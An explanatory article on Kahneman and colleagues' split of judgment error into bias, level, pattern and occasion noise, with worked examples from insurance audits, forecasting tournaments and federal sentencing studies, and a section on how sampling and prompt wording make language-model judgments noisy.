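# Bias, level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise: the parts of judgment error, in people and in language models

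## Where the framework comes from and the terms it uses

In the study of judgment, noise is unwanted variation among judgments that ought to agree. For example, two radiologists may disagree about the same scan, or one radiologist may read it differently on Monday and Friday. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average. In *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein split the total error of a group of judges into bias and noise, then split the noise by its source. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. Pattern noise arises because judges react differently to particular cases. Part of pattern noise is occasion noise, which is variation in the same judge's judgments from one occasion to the next.

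The book is about people. Language models now mark essays and screen applications too, and their answers also vary when the same request is repeated or reworded. Whether the variation between repeats is occasion noise, and the variation between wordings is pattern noise, depends a good deal on what we treat as the "judge".

### The underwriter audit

The idea came out of work for an insurance company. An underwriter reads a file and sets the premium for the risk. Any of several underwriters might get a given file, so the company wants them all to set about the same premium. Kahneman told Freakonomics that the question of whether they did simply came up, and that he ran an experiment to find out. He called it a noise audit. Several professionals independently judge the same few cases, and the investigator measures how much their answers differ.

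In *Noise* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2016), Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe the procedure they ran at two financial services organizations. Managers wrote a handful of realistic case files. About 70 professionals at one organization and about 50 at the other spent half a day assigning dollar amounts to two to four files each, as they would in their normal routine. They all worked on the same day so that nobody could leak the cases. The organizers did not tell participants the purpose, in case they agreed on answers beforehand.

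The measure was a "noise index". For two employees who judged the same case, the index is the difference between their figures divided by the average of the two. Assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so the index for that pair is 50%. The overall index is the average across all pairs. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman describes the same calculation for one pair of underwriters, whose cases concerned insuring financial firms against fraud. He had asked the company's executives to guess how far apart two underwriters picked at random would be. They said around 10%, as most people do, but the answer was 50%.

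The best-known figures come from the book, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* repeats them. The median difference was 55% among underwriters and 43% among claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. The median guess of 828 executives was 10%. If two premiums average $10,000, a 10% difference makes them $9,500 and $10,500, while a 55% difference makes them $7,250 and $12,750.

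The figures vary somewhat between accounts. The 2016 article gives averages of 48% for one organization (from 34% to 62% across six cases) and 60% for the other (from 46% to 70% across four), against an expected 5% to 10%, and does not identify either group as underwriters. The 60% group may have been the underwriters. It had "about 50" people, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* dates the audit to 2015 and counts 48 underwriters. The underwriters' median of 55% is also easily compatible with an average of 60%. Kahneman's spoken account of 2018 goes against this inference, since it gives the larger figure, about 58%, to the claims assessors. In every version, the professionals were at least four times as far apart as the executives' usual guess of 10%.

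Experience did not reduce the disagreement. Among people with five or more years on the job, it averaged 46% in one organization and 62% in the other. Kahneman and colleagues think professionals don't notice it because they are confident in their own judgment and respect their coworkers' intelligence, so they assume their coworkers would agree with them. The researchers make an exception for skills like chess and driving, where feedback is quick and clear and experts do see a situation in much the same way.

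Premiums that are too high and too low don't cancel out over a year, because each error is costly by itself. Kahneman and colleagues asked executives what it would cost their organization if the right assessment of a case was $100,000 and the professional said $115,000, or $85,000. The executives estimated high costs for both errors, and the total over a year's assessments came to billions of dollars. The article opens with a customer who accidentally sent the same file to two offices of one firm, got two very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor.

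### Judges, cases and spread

A *judge* is whatever produces the judgment. In the audits it is a person, but it can also be a language model, or a language model with one fixed set of instructions. A *case* is the thing judged, such as an insurance file, a defendant or an essay. An *occasion* is one sitting at which a judge judges a case. The *error* of a judgment is the judgment minus the true value, so it is negative when the judgment is too low.

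Variance and standard deviation measure spread. Suppose that five underwriters price one case at $7,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $13,000, for a mean of $10,000. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. With prices in thousands of dollars, it is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 5 = 4. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here 2, or $2,000, which is in the same units as the prices. The noise index of these five prices is 28% averaged over the ten possible pairs, or 26% for the median pair. The real underwriters had a median of 55%, so they were about twice as scattered.

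The noise index is easy to explain to an executive, but the theory uses variances because, unlike percentages of this kind, variances from separate sources add up to a total. The book's central equation uses squares for the same reason: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

Suppose the right premium was $12,000. The errors are then −5, −3, −2, −1 and +1 thousand dollars. Their average, −$2,000, is the bias. Their standard deviation is $2,000, the same as that of the judgments, because subtracting the true value shifts all five numbers by the same amount. An investigator can therefore measure noise without knowing the true value. Measuring bias does require the true value, since the same five judgments would have had no bias if the right premium had been $10,000.

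Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference between bias and noise with target practice. Four teams of four people shoot once each. One team hits the bull's-eye, one scatters its shots evenly around it, one clusters its shots off to the side, and one is both off-centre and scattered. Without the bull's-eye, the scattered teams still look scattered, but the team with the off-centre cluster looks just like the accurate team. The 2016 article labels the team that is only scattered B and the team that is only off-centre C, while the book swaps the letters, as the extract in Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* shows.

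This matters in practice because people often learn the correct answer late or never. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a loan goes bad, and almost never learns what became of an applicant the bank turned down. Even then, an audit gives some information about accuracy. If two underwriters are $4,000 apart on a case, at least one of them is wrong by $2,000 or more, whatever the correct figure is. Agreement doesn't show that judgments are accurate, since a bathroom scale can be consistent and still read four pounds too low every time.

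In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that "bias" can mean either an average error or a psychological mechanism that pushes a person toward a certain mistake. The error equation uses only the first meaning. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) points out that a psychological bias adds to a group's noise when it pushes different people in different directions. Radiation oncology, the paper's field, offers examples of the parts of noise. Level noise occurs when one oncologist always draws a larger outline around the tumour than her colleagues do. Pattern noise occurs when oncologists respond inconsistently to a particular subtype of tumour, and the share of it that comes from passing causes like fatigue or time pressure is occasion noise. The noise index combines all these parts into one measure.

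The definition also counts variability as noise only if it is unwanted. Kahneman is describing an organization that makes many judgments and wants them to be consistent, and he grants that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, drop this condition and count as noise any variability that has to be described with probabilities, arguing that whether it is undesirable depends on one's perspective. That is a fair point, and it applies to language models too, since the same spread of outputs is welcome when a user wants story ideas and unwelcome when a school wants an essay marked. Keeping "unwanted" in the definition at least makes one consider who is using the judgments and what they want from them.

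### Older versions of the idea

Psychologists were splitting up variation long before 2016. The nineteenth-century founders of mental measurement already thought of an observation as a true score plus some noise, and for the most part, Sundh and colleagues write, their successors treated the noise as a nuisance to get rid of. There were exceptions. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of the first half of the twentieth century, pictured a judge as someone who looks at the world through a lens made of cues. A doctor cannot see the disease itself, only the temperature, the blood count and the shadow on the scan. Later researchers turned the picture into an equation, which in its simplest form is

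accuracy = predictability × matching × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Predictability is how well the cues could predict the truth if they were weighted in the best way. Matching is how closely the judge's own weighting agrees with the best one, and consistency is how reliably the judge applies that weighting from case to case. Suppose predictability is 0.8 and the judge weights the cues perfectly, so matching is 1, but consistency is only 0.7. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the judge can't raise it by learning more about the weights. Sundh and colleagues report that studies in this tradition typically found inconsistency to be a more important limit on human judgment than cognitive bias, which is close to the book's main message.

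Textbooks on educational testing start from the same formula, observed score = true score + error. In the 1960s and 1970s the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and his co-workers divided that single error term into parts, in what they called generalizability theory. A pupil's mark may depend on the examiner, the question and the day, and the theory assigns a separate variance to each of these factors and to each combination of them. If the examiner is treated as the judge and the pupil's work as the case, the theory already contains most of the book's split.

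The critics who said that the idea was not new have a good case. *Signal failure*, Michael Blastland's review of the book in Prospect, observed that noise was already a fashionable subject by 2012 and suggested that noise in judgment may be just another word for subjectivity. Kahneman told Nesterak that the error equation is "completely trivial", though very important once one thinks about it. He also called the book premature in a way, because he had spent six or seven years on noise and would have liked to spend twenty.

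A reviewer for Div46 Amplifier's *Measurement*, who starts from the textbook formula for test scores, thinks the book goes beyond that formula. Its most useful additions seem to be practical: plain names for the parts of noise, a cheap experiment that any organization can run on itself, and the insistence that noise deserves as much attention as bias. The names are also a partial answer to Blastland, because "subjectivity" covers both the harsh judge and the tired judge, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

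Another complaint is that the recommendations in *Noise* rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. Gaurav Sood makes this complaint, and the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with him in the blog post *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, though both think the topic is worth a book. This should lower confidence in the remedies and in some of the more striking anecdotes. It matters much less for the decomposition, which is algebra and holds for any table of numbers, including one that a language model has filled in.

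### Runs and wordings in a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the draws are, since each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature). Suppose a model is marking an essay, the only serious candidates for the next token are "7" and "8", and "7" scores one unit higher. The software draws "7" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2 and 88% at temperature 0.5, and the figure approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. When the model writes out some reasoning before it gives the mark, a different draw early on can change the rest of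 the answer.

Kahneman and colleagues recommended algorithms as the most radical solution to noise, because a formula always returns the same output for the same input. A language model is also an algorithm, but at ordinary sampling temperatures it can return different outputs for the same input, so the terms used to describe noise seem to fit it. These terms could be matched to language models in two ways.

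Under this proposal, each run of a model on exactly the same input counts as a separate occasion. The judge (the model) and the case (the input) stay fixed while the random draws change, much as a radiologist and a scan stay fixed while the radiologist's mood changes. The variance between runs is therefore the model's occasion noise.

A model may mark one essay higher and another lower when "Rate this essay from 1 to 10" is reworded as "Give this essay a mark out of 10", even though both prompts ask for the same thing. On this proposal, such prompt sensitivity is pattern noise, because the change of wording alters how the model responds to particular cases.

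The correspondence between wordings and pattern noise is the weaker of the two. If the judge is a model with a fixed prompt, two wordings make two judges, which may differ in overall severity as well as in their reactions to particular essays, so some of the variation is level noise. If the judge is the model alone and each teacher words the request herself, the differences in wording produce occasion noise. If a school uses one prompt for every essay, repeating the run will not reveal how the wording affects the marks, because the same wording is used every time.

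## The error equation, derived and worked through

Suppose two claims adjusters, the judges in this example, each estimate the final cost of two insurance claims. Claim A turns out to cost $10,000 and claim B $20,000. Each adjuster estimates each claim twice, a few months apart, without remembering the earlier figure. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

| | Claim A (true cost 10) | Claim B (true cost 20) | Average error |
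|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 16, 14 (errors +6, +4) | 24, 26 (errors +4, +6) | +5 |
| Judge 2 | 8, 10 (errors −2, 0) | 24, 22 (errors +4, +2) | +1 |
| Average error | +2 | +4 | +3 |

The squares of the eight errors add up to 128, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 128 / 8 = 16. Its square root is 4, which means a typical estimate is off by about $4,000. The error equation divides the 16 among the sources of error.

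### One claim

Take claim A alone, and call the error of a judgment e and the average of the four errors b. Each error is then the average plus a remainder, e = b + d. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the remainder the "noisy error", as Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, reports. It is positive when the error is larger than the bias and negative when it is smaller. Squaring both sides gives

e² = b² + 2bd + d²

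Now average this over the four judgments. The bias b is the same for all of them, so b² stays as it is. The average of d² is the variance of the judgments, which is noise². The cross term averages to 2b times the average of d, and the average of d is zero, because deviations from an average always cancel out. What remains is

MSE = bias² + noise²

For claim A, b is 2 and the remainders are +4, +2, −4 and −2. The cross terms are 16, 8, −16 and −8, which sum to zero. The squared remainders average 10, and adding b² = 4 gives 14. Squaring the errors directly gives the same answer, (36 + 16 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 14. The derivation doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that the judges are independent.

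The equation does need squares. Ignoring signs, the four errors have an average size of 3, but the bias is 2 and the remainders have an average size of 3, which add up to 5. The book traces the use of squares to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who took the best estimate to be the one with the smallest total squared error. That estimate is the average of the measurements because, by the same algebra, their average squared distance from any number c is their variance plus (average − c)², which is smallest when c is the average. Squared error is therefore consistent with the practice of averaging several measurements of the same thing.

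Machine learning also has a split into bias, variance and noise, but the words mean something else there. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), which compares automatic scores for machine-written text with human ratings, uses "noise" for the error in the human ratings. Kahneman's noise is closer to what machine learning calls variance. The adjusters' table has no noise in the paper's sense, because the true costs are exact.

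### Two claims

For claim B the bias is 4 and the noise² is 2, so the MSE is 16 + 2 = 18. Averaging the two claims gives an MSE of 16 and a noise² of 6. The bias is 2 on claim A and 4 on claim B, so the overall bias is 3 and its square is 9, but the average of the two squared biases is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. The extra 1 is the variance of the claims' average errors around 3, called the *shared case error*. The judges as a group overestimate claim A by 1 less than their average of 3, and claim B by 1 more.

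The noise² of 6 also has parts. An error in a table like this one is the sum of five pieces:

error = bias + shared case error + level error + stable pattern error + occasion error

The bias is 3 for every judgment. The shared case error is −1 for claim A and +1 for claim B. The level error is +2 for Judge 1, whose average error of 5 is 2 above the overall average, and −2 for Judge 2.

Adding those three pieces gives a predicted overestimate of 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 for Judge 1 on claim A. He actually overestimates it by 5 on average, so his stable pattern error on A is +1. On claim B the prediction is 6 and he averages 5, so his pattern error is −1. Judge 2's pattern errors are −1 on A and +1 on B. Each judge's two estimates of the same claim differ by 2, so each estimate lies 1 above or below their average, which is its occasion error. Judge 1's first estimate of claim A is 6 too high, which breaks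 down as 3 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1.

Squaring the five-piece sum produces ten cross terms, and they all average to zero. Take the one that multiplies level error by shared case error. Within claim A the shared case error is fixed at −1 while the level errors are +2 and −2 equally often, so the products cancel, and the same happens within claim B. The cancellation depends on a crossed and balanced design, in which every judge meets every case equally often. If Judge 1 had seen claim B far more often than claim A, his severity and the difficulty of claim B would be partly mixed up. With a balanced table, the result is

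MSE = bias² + variance of shared case errors + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

16 = 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1

This split describes these eight numbers exactly, but it is a biased estimate of how the company's adjusters behave in general. Judge 1's two estimates of claim A average 15, but a hundred estimates might have averaged 14 or 17, and two numbers always lie closer to their own average than to the long-run one. The split therefore understates occasion noise. Some of the chance variation also remains in the averages, where it is counted as pattern noise, level noise or bias. If the adjusters and claims are random samples from larger groups, the standard statistical correction (analysis of variance) changes 9, 1, 4, 1 and 1 to 5, 0, 6, 3 and 2. The total is still 16, but the shares are quite different, and with so few numbers even the corrected shares are little better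 than guesses.

### How the book treats shared case error

The short equation is exact for one case, but with several cases, whether it holds depends on how "noise" is defined. Wahid and colleagues, summarizing the book, describe noise both as the variability of errors and as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical. These are equal for a single claim but differ across the whole table. The eight errors have a variance of 7 around their average, and adding the squared bias of 9 gives the mean squared error of 16. Judgments of the same claim have an average variance of 6, so the same sum gives 15. The missing 1 is the shared case error, which counts as noise only under the first definition.

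Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein seem to move from one to the other without comment. They introduce the equation with a chart that, as Hai-Jew describes it, has one true value and a bell curve of guesses around some other point, so the question doesn't arise. The full sum comes much later, as a diagram of nested right-angled triangles. In Advisor Perspectives' *Understanding Our Dismal Ability to Forecast* (2021), the investment writer William Bernstein complains that the book has no written equation for it, and he reconstructs one from the diagram as bias² plus level noise² plus stable pattern noise² plus occasion noise². For the adjusters, this comes to 15. The sum equals the total error only if the judges as a group are wrong by the same amount on every case.

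To close the gap, one can either let each case have its own bias and average the squares, which gives 10 + 6, or keep a single overall bias and add the fifth term. The fifth term should not be left out, because it can be the largest. Suppose both adjusters had put down $15,000 for both claims, every time. They would agree perfectly, so there would be no noise. They would be $5,000 too high on claim A and $5,000 too low on claim B, so the overall bias would be zero. The fifth term would then make up the entire MSE of 25, which is higher than the original 16.

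One likely cause of shared case error is that everybody lacks the same facts. The book calls this "objective ignorance" and discusses it at length, but gives it no term in the equation. In hiring, judges' predictions of candidates' performance correlate with actual performance at only 0.28, a figure Hai-Jew cites from the book. Noise accounts for some of the error in these predictions, but probably not most of it. A simple formula has no noise, and adding a constant removes its average error on past cases, yet the book concludes that such models are consistently better than people "but not much better". Much of the error in this kind of prediction must therefore remain after noise and bias are removed.

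### What follows from adding squares

Hai-Jew quotes the book's main practical conclusion, that cutting noise helps as much as cutting bias "by the same amount". This is true when the amounts are measured in squares. Eliminating the adjusters' level noise would lower the MSE by 4, from 16 to 12, and so would lowering bias² from 9 to 5. But equal cuts in dollars lower the MSE by different amounts. Reducing the bias from 3 to 2 lowers it by 5, while reducing level noise from 2 to 1 lowers it by 3 and reducing occasion noise from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1. An organization therefore gains most per dollar cut from a component by starting with the largest one.

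Reducing noise lowers the MSE even when the bias stays the same, which many people find odd. If all the noise were removed and the averages stayed the same, both adjusters would always put claim A at 12 and claim B at 24, and the MSE would fall from 16 to 10. Not every estimate would improve. Judge 2 once got claim A exactly right, and that estimate would now be $2,000 too high.

Opposite errors do not cancel in the MSE, just as overpriced and underpriced premiums do not cancel out for an insurer. The calculation squares each error before adding, so the level errors of +2 and −2 contribute 4 to the MSE even though they sum to zero. Pattern errors also contribute, although by construction they sum to zero for every judge and for every case.

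The equation adds up the parts of error, but it doesn't imply that a company can change one part without changing the others. Kahneman and his co-authors acknowledge that some ways of reducing noise may introduce other errors, including systematic bias. Suppose a company required every adjuster to add 20% for inflation. The rule would make the estimates more uniform if only some adjusters had been adding it, but it would make every estimate too high if prices had been flat.

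A noise audit is done without true values, so it cannot measure bias or shared case error. If the true costs had been 12 and 24, bias and shared case error would both be zero and the MSE would be 6, but an auditor with only the eight estimates would report the same noise as before. Kahneman told Nesterak he suspected that noise is often a more serious source of error than bias. Testing this requires outcomes as well as judgments, and the outcomes must fit a squared-error scale, which rules out yes/no verdicts and judgments without a true value.

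### Separating missing information from noise

Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers used a large forecasting tournament, where outcomes are known, to build a different decomposition, the BIN model, which has a separate term for missing information. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov et al., 2021) explains the model's three parts with coins. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and a forecaster states the probability that both tosses are heads. A forecaster who knows nothing should always say 0.25. One who has seen the first toss should say 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. Her forecasts vary with the outcome, so that variation is *information*. A forecaster who has seen neither toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time shows *bias* by saying 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

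For *noise*, suppose the researcher reports two tosses and the forecaster doesn't realize that only one belongs to the game. He says 1 if both reported tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. His forecasts still average 0.25, so he has no bias. Their variance is 0.1875, against 0.0625 for the forecaster who saw one relevant toss. Only 0.0625 of his variance is related to the outcome, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

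The information term and shared case error overlap but are not the same. If every forecaster sees the first toss and reasons correctly, they always agree and their errors average zero. Their mean squared error is still 0.125, because after a head they all say 0.5 and the answer is either 1 or 0. This error is entirely shared case error and comes entirely from missing information.

If half the forecasters now see the first toss and the other half see the second, a head followed by a tail leads half of them to say 0.5 and half to say 0. The mean squared error is still 0.125, but about 0.031 of it is now disagreement, which would count as pattern noise in a noise audit. In the BIN model none of this is noise, because each forecaster responds only to a toss that matters. But if all the forecasters see the same irrelevant toss and mistake it for the first one, they agree perfectly, so an audit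 finds no noise, while in the BIN model all the variation in their forecasts is noise. Satopää and colleagues write that forecasts of one event can resemble each other because of shared information or shared misconceptions.

So "noise" means disagreement between judgments in the error equation, but variation unrelated to the outcome in the BIN model. Both definitions are reasonable. An insurer that wants its offices to quote the same price cares about disagreement, whereas an intelligence agency making a single forecast probably cares more about variation unrelated to the outcome.

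To apply the model to real events, the researchers imagine a hidden quantity for each event, the sum of everything relevant to it. The event happens if this quantity is above zero. Each forecaster has a reading of the quantity. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average quantity. Information is the covariance between the reading and the quantity, from 0 for total ignorance to 1 for omniscience, and noise is the remaining variance in the reading. The forecaster converts the reading into a probability, believing the reading has no bias or noise. This assumption is necessary because forecasters who knew their own flaws would correct for them, and their forecasts would look like those of unbiased people with less information.

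The data came from the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The main analysis used forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. "Yes" always stood for a change in the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. The analysis measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

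The organizers had designed a short training course to reduce psychological biases such as neglect of base rates. It improved the average Brier score of people working alone from 0.21 to 0.19. According to the model, it did so almost entirely by reducing noise. The reduction in noise lowered the expected score by 6.2% of the untrained group's score, while the reduction in bias lowered it by 0.8% and information contributed nothing.

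The "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year, worked in elite teams and scored 0.08, against 0.19 for untrained individuals on the same 140 questions. They had more information (0.60 against 0.32) and less noise (0.28 against 1.02). Untrained individuals tended to overestimate the chance of change, with a bias of 0.36, and the superforecasters slightly underestimated it, with a bias of −0.09. Less noise took 23.5% off the untrained group's expected score, less bias 15.0% and more information 8.1%. Half the improvement therefore came from less noise, contrary to the popular picture of superforecasters as people who spot clues that others miss.

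Across all the comparisons, the model implies that removing noise entirely would cut the less accurate group's Brier score by roughly 50%, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each cut it by about 25%. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), by the same researchers, found that simple averaging of forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

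These figures support Kahneman's suspicion, though less directly than they seem to, partly because the shares are to some extent a matter of convention. Unlike the terms of the error equation, the three BIN components interact, so the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are improved. If forecasters know nothing and say 0 or 1 at random about events that happen half the time, their Brier score is 0.5. Giving them perfect information while leaving the extreme noise in place keeps the score at 0.5, so removing the noise afterwards gets credit for the whole improvement. If the noise is removed first, they all say 0.5 and score 0.25, so noise and information get credit for 0.25 each. Satopää and colleagues average over every possible order, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value, which here credits noise with 0.375 and information with 0.125.

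In the model, overconfidence also counts as noise. A forecaster who pushes every probability too far toward 0 or 1 would raise the noise figure even if she gave the same answer every time, and most people would call that a bias. The superforecasters' low noise is also less surprising because they were selected for consistently good scores.

More generally, the noise term may pick up anything systematic that the model leaves out. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge this but offer some evidence against it. In a pilot experiment, people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game. The researchers gave one group more rounds to study, altered moves at random in both directions for a second group, and altered them in only one direction for a third. The model correctly attributed these changes to information, noise and bias, respectively.

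The model has one noise figure for each group of forecasters, so it doesn't show what the noise consists of. It can't distinguish a forecaster who always expects upheaval from one who expects it only in the Middle East, or from one who expects it only on certain days.

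## Level noise and pattern noise: how judges differ from one another

The adjusters' table listed errors, but level noise and pattern noise can also be worked out from the judgments alone. In this invented table, three judges sentence the same robber and the same fraudster to years in prison:

| | Robbery | Fraud | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| Judge B | 8 | 6 | 7 |
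| Judge C | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Case average | 10 | 4 | 7 |

A judge's *level* is their row average minus the overall average, so it is +2 for Judge A, 0 for Judge B and −2 for Judge C. Level noise is the standard deviation of the levels, here √(8/3), or about 1.6 years.

Each cell also has a remainder, which corresponds to the adjusters' pattern errors. For Judge B and the robber, the averages predict 7 + 10 − 7 = 10 years and he gives 8, so the remainder is −2. His remainder for the fraudster is +2. Judges A and C both have remainders of +1 for the robber and −1 for the fraudster. Pattern noise is the standard deviation of the six remainders, √2, or about 1.4 years. Judge B gives the robber a shorter sentence than Judge C does, even though Judge C is the most lenient on average.

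The sentences in each column have a variance of 14/3, which is 8/3 for level noise plus 2 for pattern noise. Wahid and colleagues write the rule as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Differences between the column averages don't count as noise, because a robbery and a fraud may well deserve different sentences.

### Sixteen cases and 208 federal judges

The book relies on a real table of this kind from *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). In the autumn of 1979, interviewers met 264 US federal judges in person for about 90 minutes each and showed each judge 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case gave seven facts: the crime, the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether he pleaded guilty, the sum of money, and either the use of a weapon (for robbery) or membership of a criminal organization (for fraud). The researchers chose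 extreme values for these facts, such as sums under $1,000 or over $100,000, and balanced them across the cases. Judges could impose any combination of prison, supervised time and a fine, and they stated the time the offender should actually serve.

The analysis covers 208 of the judges. Their average prison term was 7 years, but they disagreed widely. According to the book, all of them chose prison in only three of the 16 cases, and in a case where the average term was 1.1 years, one judge chose 15 years.

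Clancy and colleagues divided the variation in prison time like this:

| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 49,735 | 45% | 3,316 |
| Judges | 23,916 | 21% | 116 |
| Interactions | 37,985 | 34% | 12 |

A mean square is the sum of squares divided by the number of independent comparisons. There are 15 comparisons for the cases (one fewer than 16), 207 for the judges, and 15 × 207 = 3,105 for the interactions. The units are years squared, which one can check from the effect of the crime. Robbery added 33 months (2.75 years) to the average sentence, and fraud reduced it by the same amount. Over 208 × 16 sentences, this effect alone contributes about 25,000 to the sum of squares for cases.

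The whole 34% attributed to interactions appears to be the judge-by-case remainder. Sixteen cases allow only 15 independent comparisons, and the first line of the table uses all of them, so it already includes every difference between case averages. Clancy and colleagues instead describe the interactions as a mixture, some between a judge and a case and others between two facts of the case, as when pleading guilty helps an accomplice more than a ringleader.

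Pattern noise is √12, or about 3.5 years. Level noise needs the same correction for chance as the adjusters' figures, because a judge whose remainders happen to be mostly positive will look harsh. The mean square for judges, 116, is 16 times the variance of their averages, and chance contributes 12 of that 116. The square of level noise is therefore (116 − 12) / 16 = 6.5, and level noise is about 2.5 years. Together they give a system noise of √(6.5 + 12), or 4.3 years, on an average sentence of 7 years.

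If courts measured every judge's overall severity and corrected for it perfectly, the spread would fall only from 4.3 years to 3.5. The remaining differences are large enough to change which judge is harsher in a given case. If they and overall severity both follow bell curves, the more lenient of two judges would give the longer sentence about 30% of the time. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes research in which such reversals were frequent among real judges, though they largely cancelled out in the statistics that economists compute from the random assignment of judges to cases. Because each defendant is sentenced only once, the reversals don't cancel out for that person.

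Kahneman and colleagues summarize the study as finding an average sentence of 7 years and a difference of 3.5 years between two randomly chosen judges. The average matches, but the difference is smaller than the mean squares imply, since two draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.3 years are 4.9 years apart on average. Kahneman and colleagues do not say how they calculated the difference. Their 3.5 equals the remainder above only by coincidence, because a gap between two judges also includes their difference in level.

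### What is in the remainder

Calling it a remainder makes it seem shapeless, but part of it has a clear structure. Clancy and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in prison time comes from judges reacting differently to one fact of the case:

| Judges differ in their response to | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Type of offence | 11.7% |
| Criminal record | 4.8% |
| Sum of money | 2.3% |
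| Age | 1.5% |
| Role in the crime | 1.5% |
| Guilty plea or trial | 1.0% |

The six comparisons in this table add up to 22.8%, or two-thirds of the remainder. This somewhat overstates how much of the remainder is structured, because purely random remainders would also produce small differences in how judges seem to treat, for example, the young and the old. The other nine of the 15 comparisons share the remaining 11.2%, about 1.2% each. The figures for age, role and plea are unremarkable compared with that average. The figure for type of offence is nearly ten times the average and the figure for criminal record is four times, so these two effects are almost certainly real.

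On average the judges gave robbers 5.5 years more than fraudsters, but this gap varied between judges, with a standard deviation of just under four years. Some judges evidently thought the two crimes about equally serious, while others would have added eight or nine years for robbery. Clancy and colleagues concluded that judges disagree about how serious white-collar crime is compared with common crime.

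Offence, record and money account for roughly 5 of the 12 squared years in the remainder. The other 7 could be subtler stable reactions, such as sternness toward older first offenders who steal a lot, or occasion noise. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the table doesn't show whether a judge is always hard on case 9 or was hard on it only that afternoon. Separating the two requires the same judge to sentence the same case more than once.

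Clancy and colleagues recognized that judges may be unstable over time, left this out of the study, and concluded that they had probably underestimated the total disparity. That seems wrong, because any day-to-day variation in a judge's sentences already affects the one sentence recorded for each case and so widens the spread across judges. The design doesn't separate this occasion noise from the other kinds. Variation on a single case ends up in the remainder, while a bad mood that lengthens all 16 sentences counts as level noise.

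One check suggests that little of the remainder was momentary. Later in the interview, judges rated separately how much each fact should raise or lower a sentence. Their ratings agreed closely with the sentences they had given, with some correlations above 0.9. This shows that their views were stable over an hour or so, but not that they would be stable over months.

### From seven facts to a hundred pages

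A judge who reads seven facts on a card has to imagine the rest of the case, and different judges may imagine different things. Clancy and colleagues admitted that more information might have reduced the disagreement, but said that judges and parole officials in earlier research used only about five factors anyway. They also warned against treating their figures as precise measures of real sentences.

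Data on real sentences give some support to this warning. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared federal judges with similar caseloads. In 1986–87 the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. The level noise of 2.5 years in the interviews implies a typical gap of around 40%. The two studies measured different things (nominal sentences in one, time the offender should serve in the other), but short, extreme vignettes do seem to exaggerate how much judges differ in level.

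Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, used a Polish exam for future judges instead of vignettes. Candidates have 390 minutes to read a court file of over 100 pages, write a judgment and justify it at length. All 232 candidates had the same file. Their careers depended on the result, and they were all at the same early stage, so neither carelessness nor differences in experience should explain much of the disagreement.

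They still disagreed. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. For the same theft, some would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine worth six Big Macs, while others chose four months in prison or 300 hours of community service. Candidates who chose the same type of punishment often differed on the amount.

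So the disagreement in the American interviews was not just due to thin descriptions. An exam is artificial too, since candidates may write what they expect the examiners to like, but that would probably make their answers more alike. The exam can't show what kind of noise this is, because it included only one offender. A candidate who chose prison may be harsh with everybody, or just with this defendant.

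### Which part is larger

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively rank stable pattern noise first, level noise second and occasion noise last. The economist Arnold Kling, in his review for Econlib, quotes their view that noise is "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions". A slide on the National Academies website states without qualification, "Pattern noise is the biggest". In their own summary of the book, Kahneman and colleagues say only that pattern noise is the largest "in many cases".

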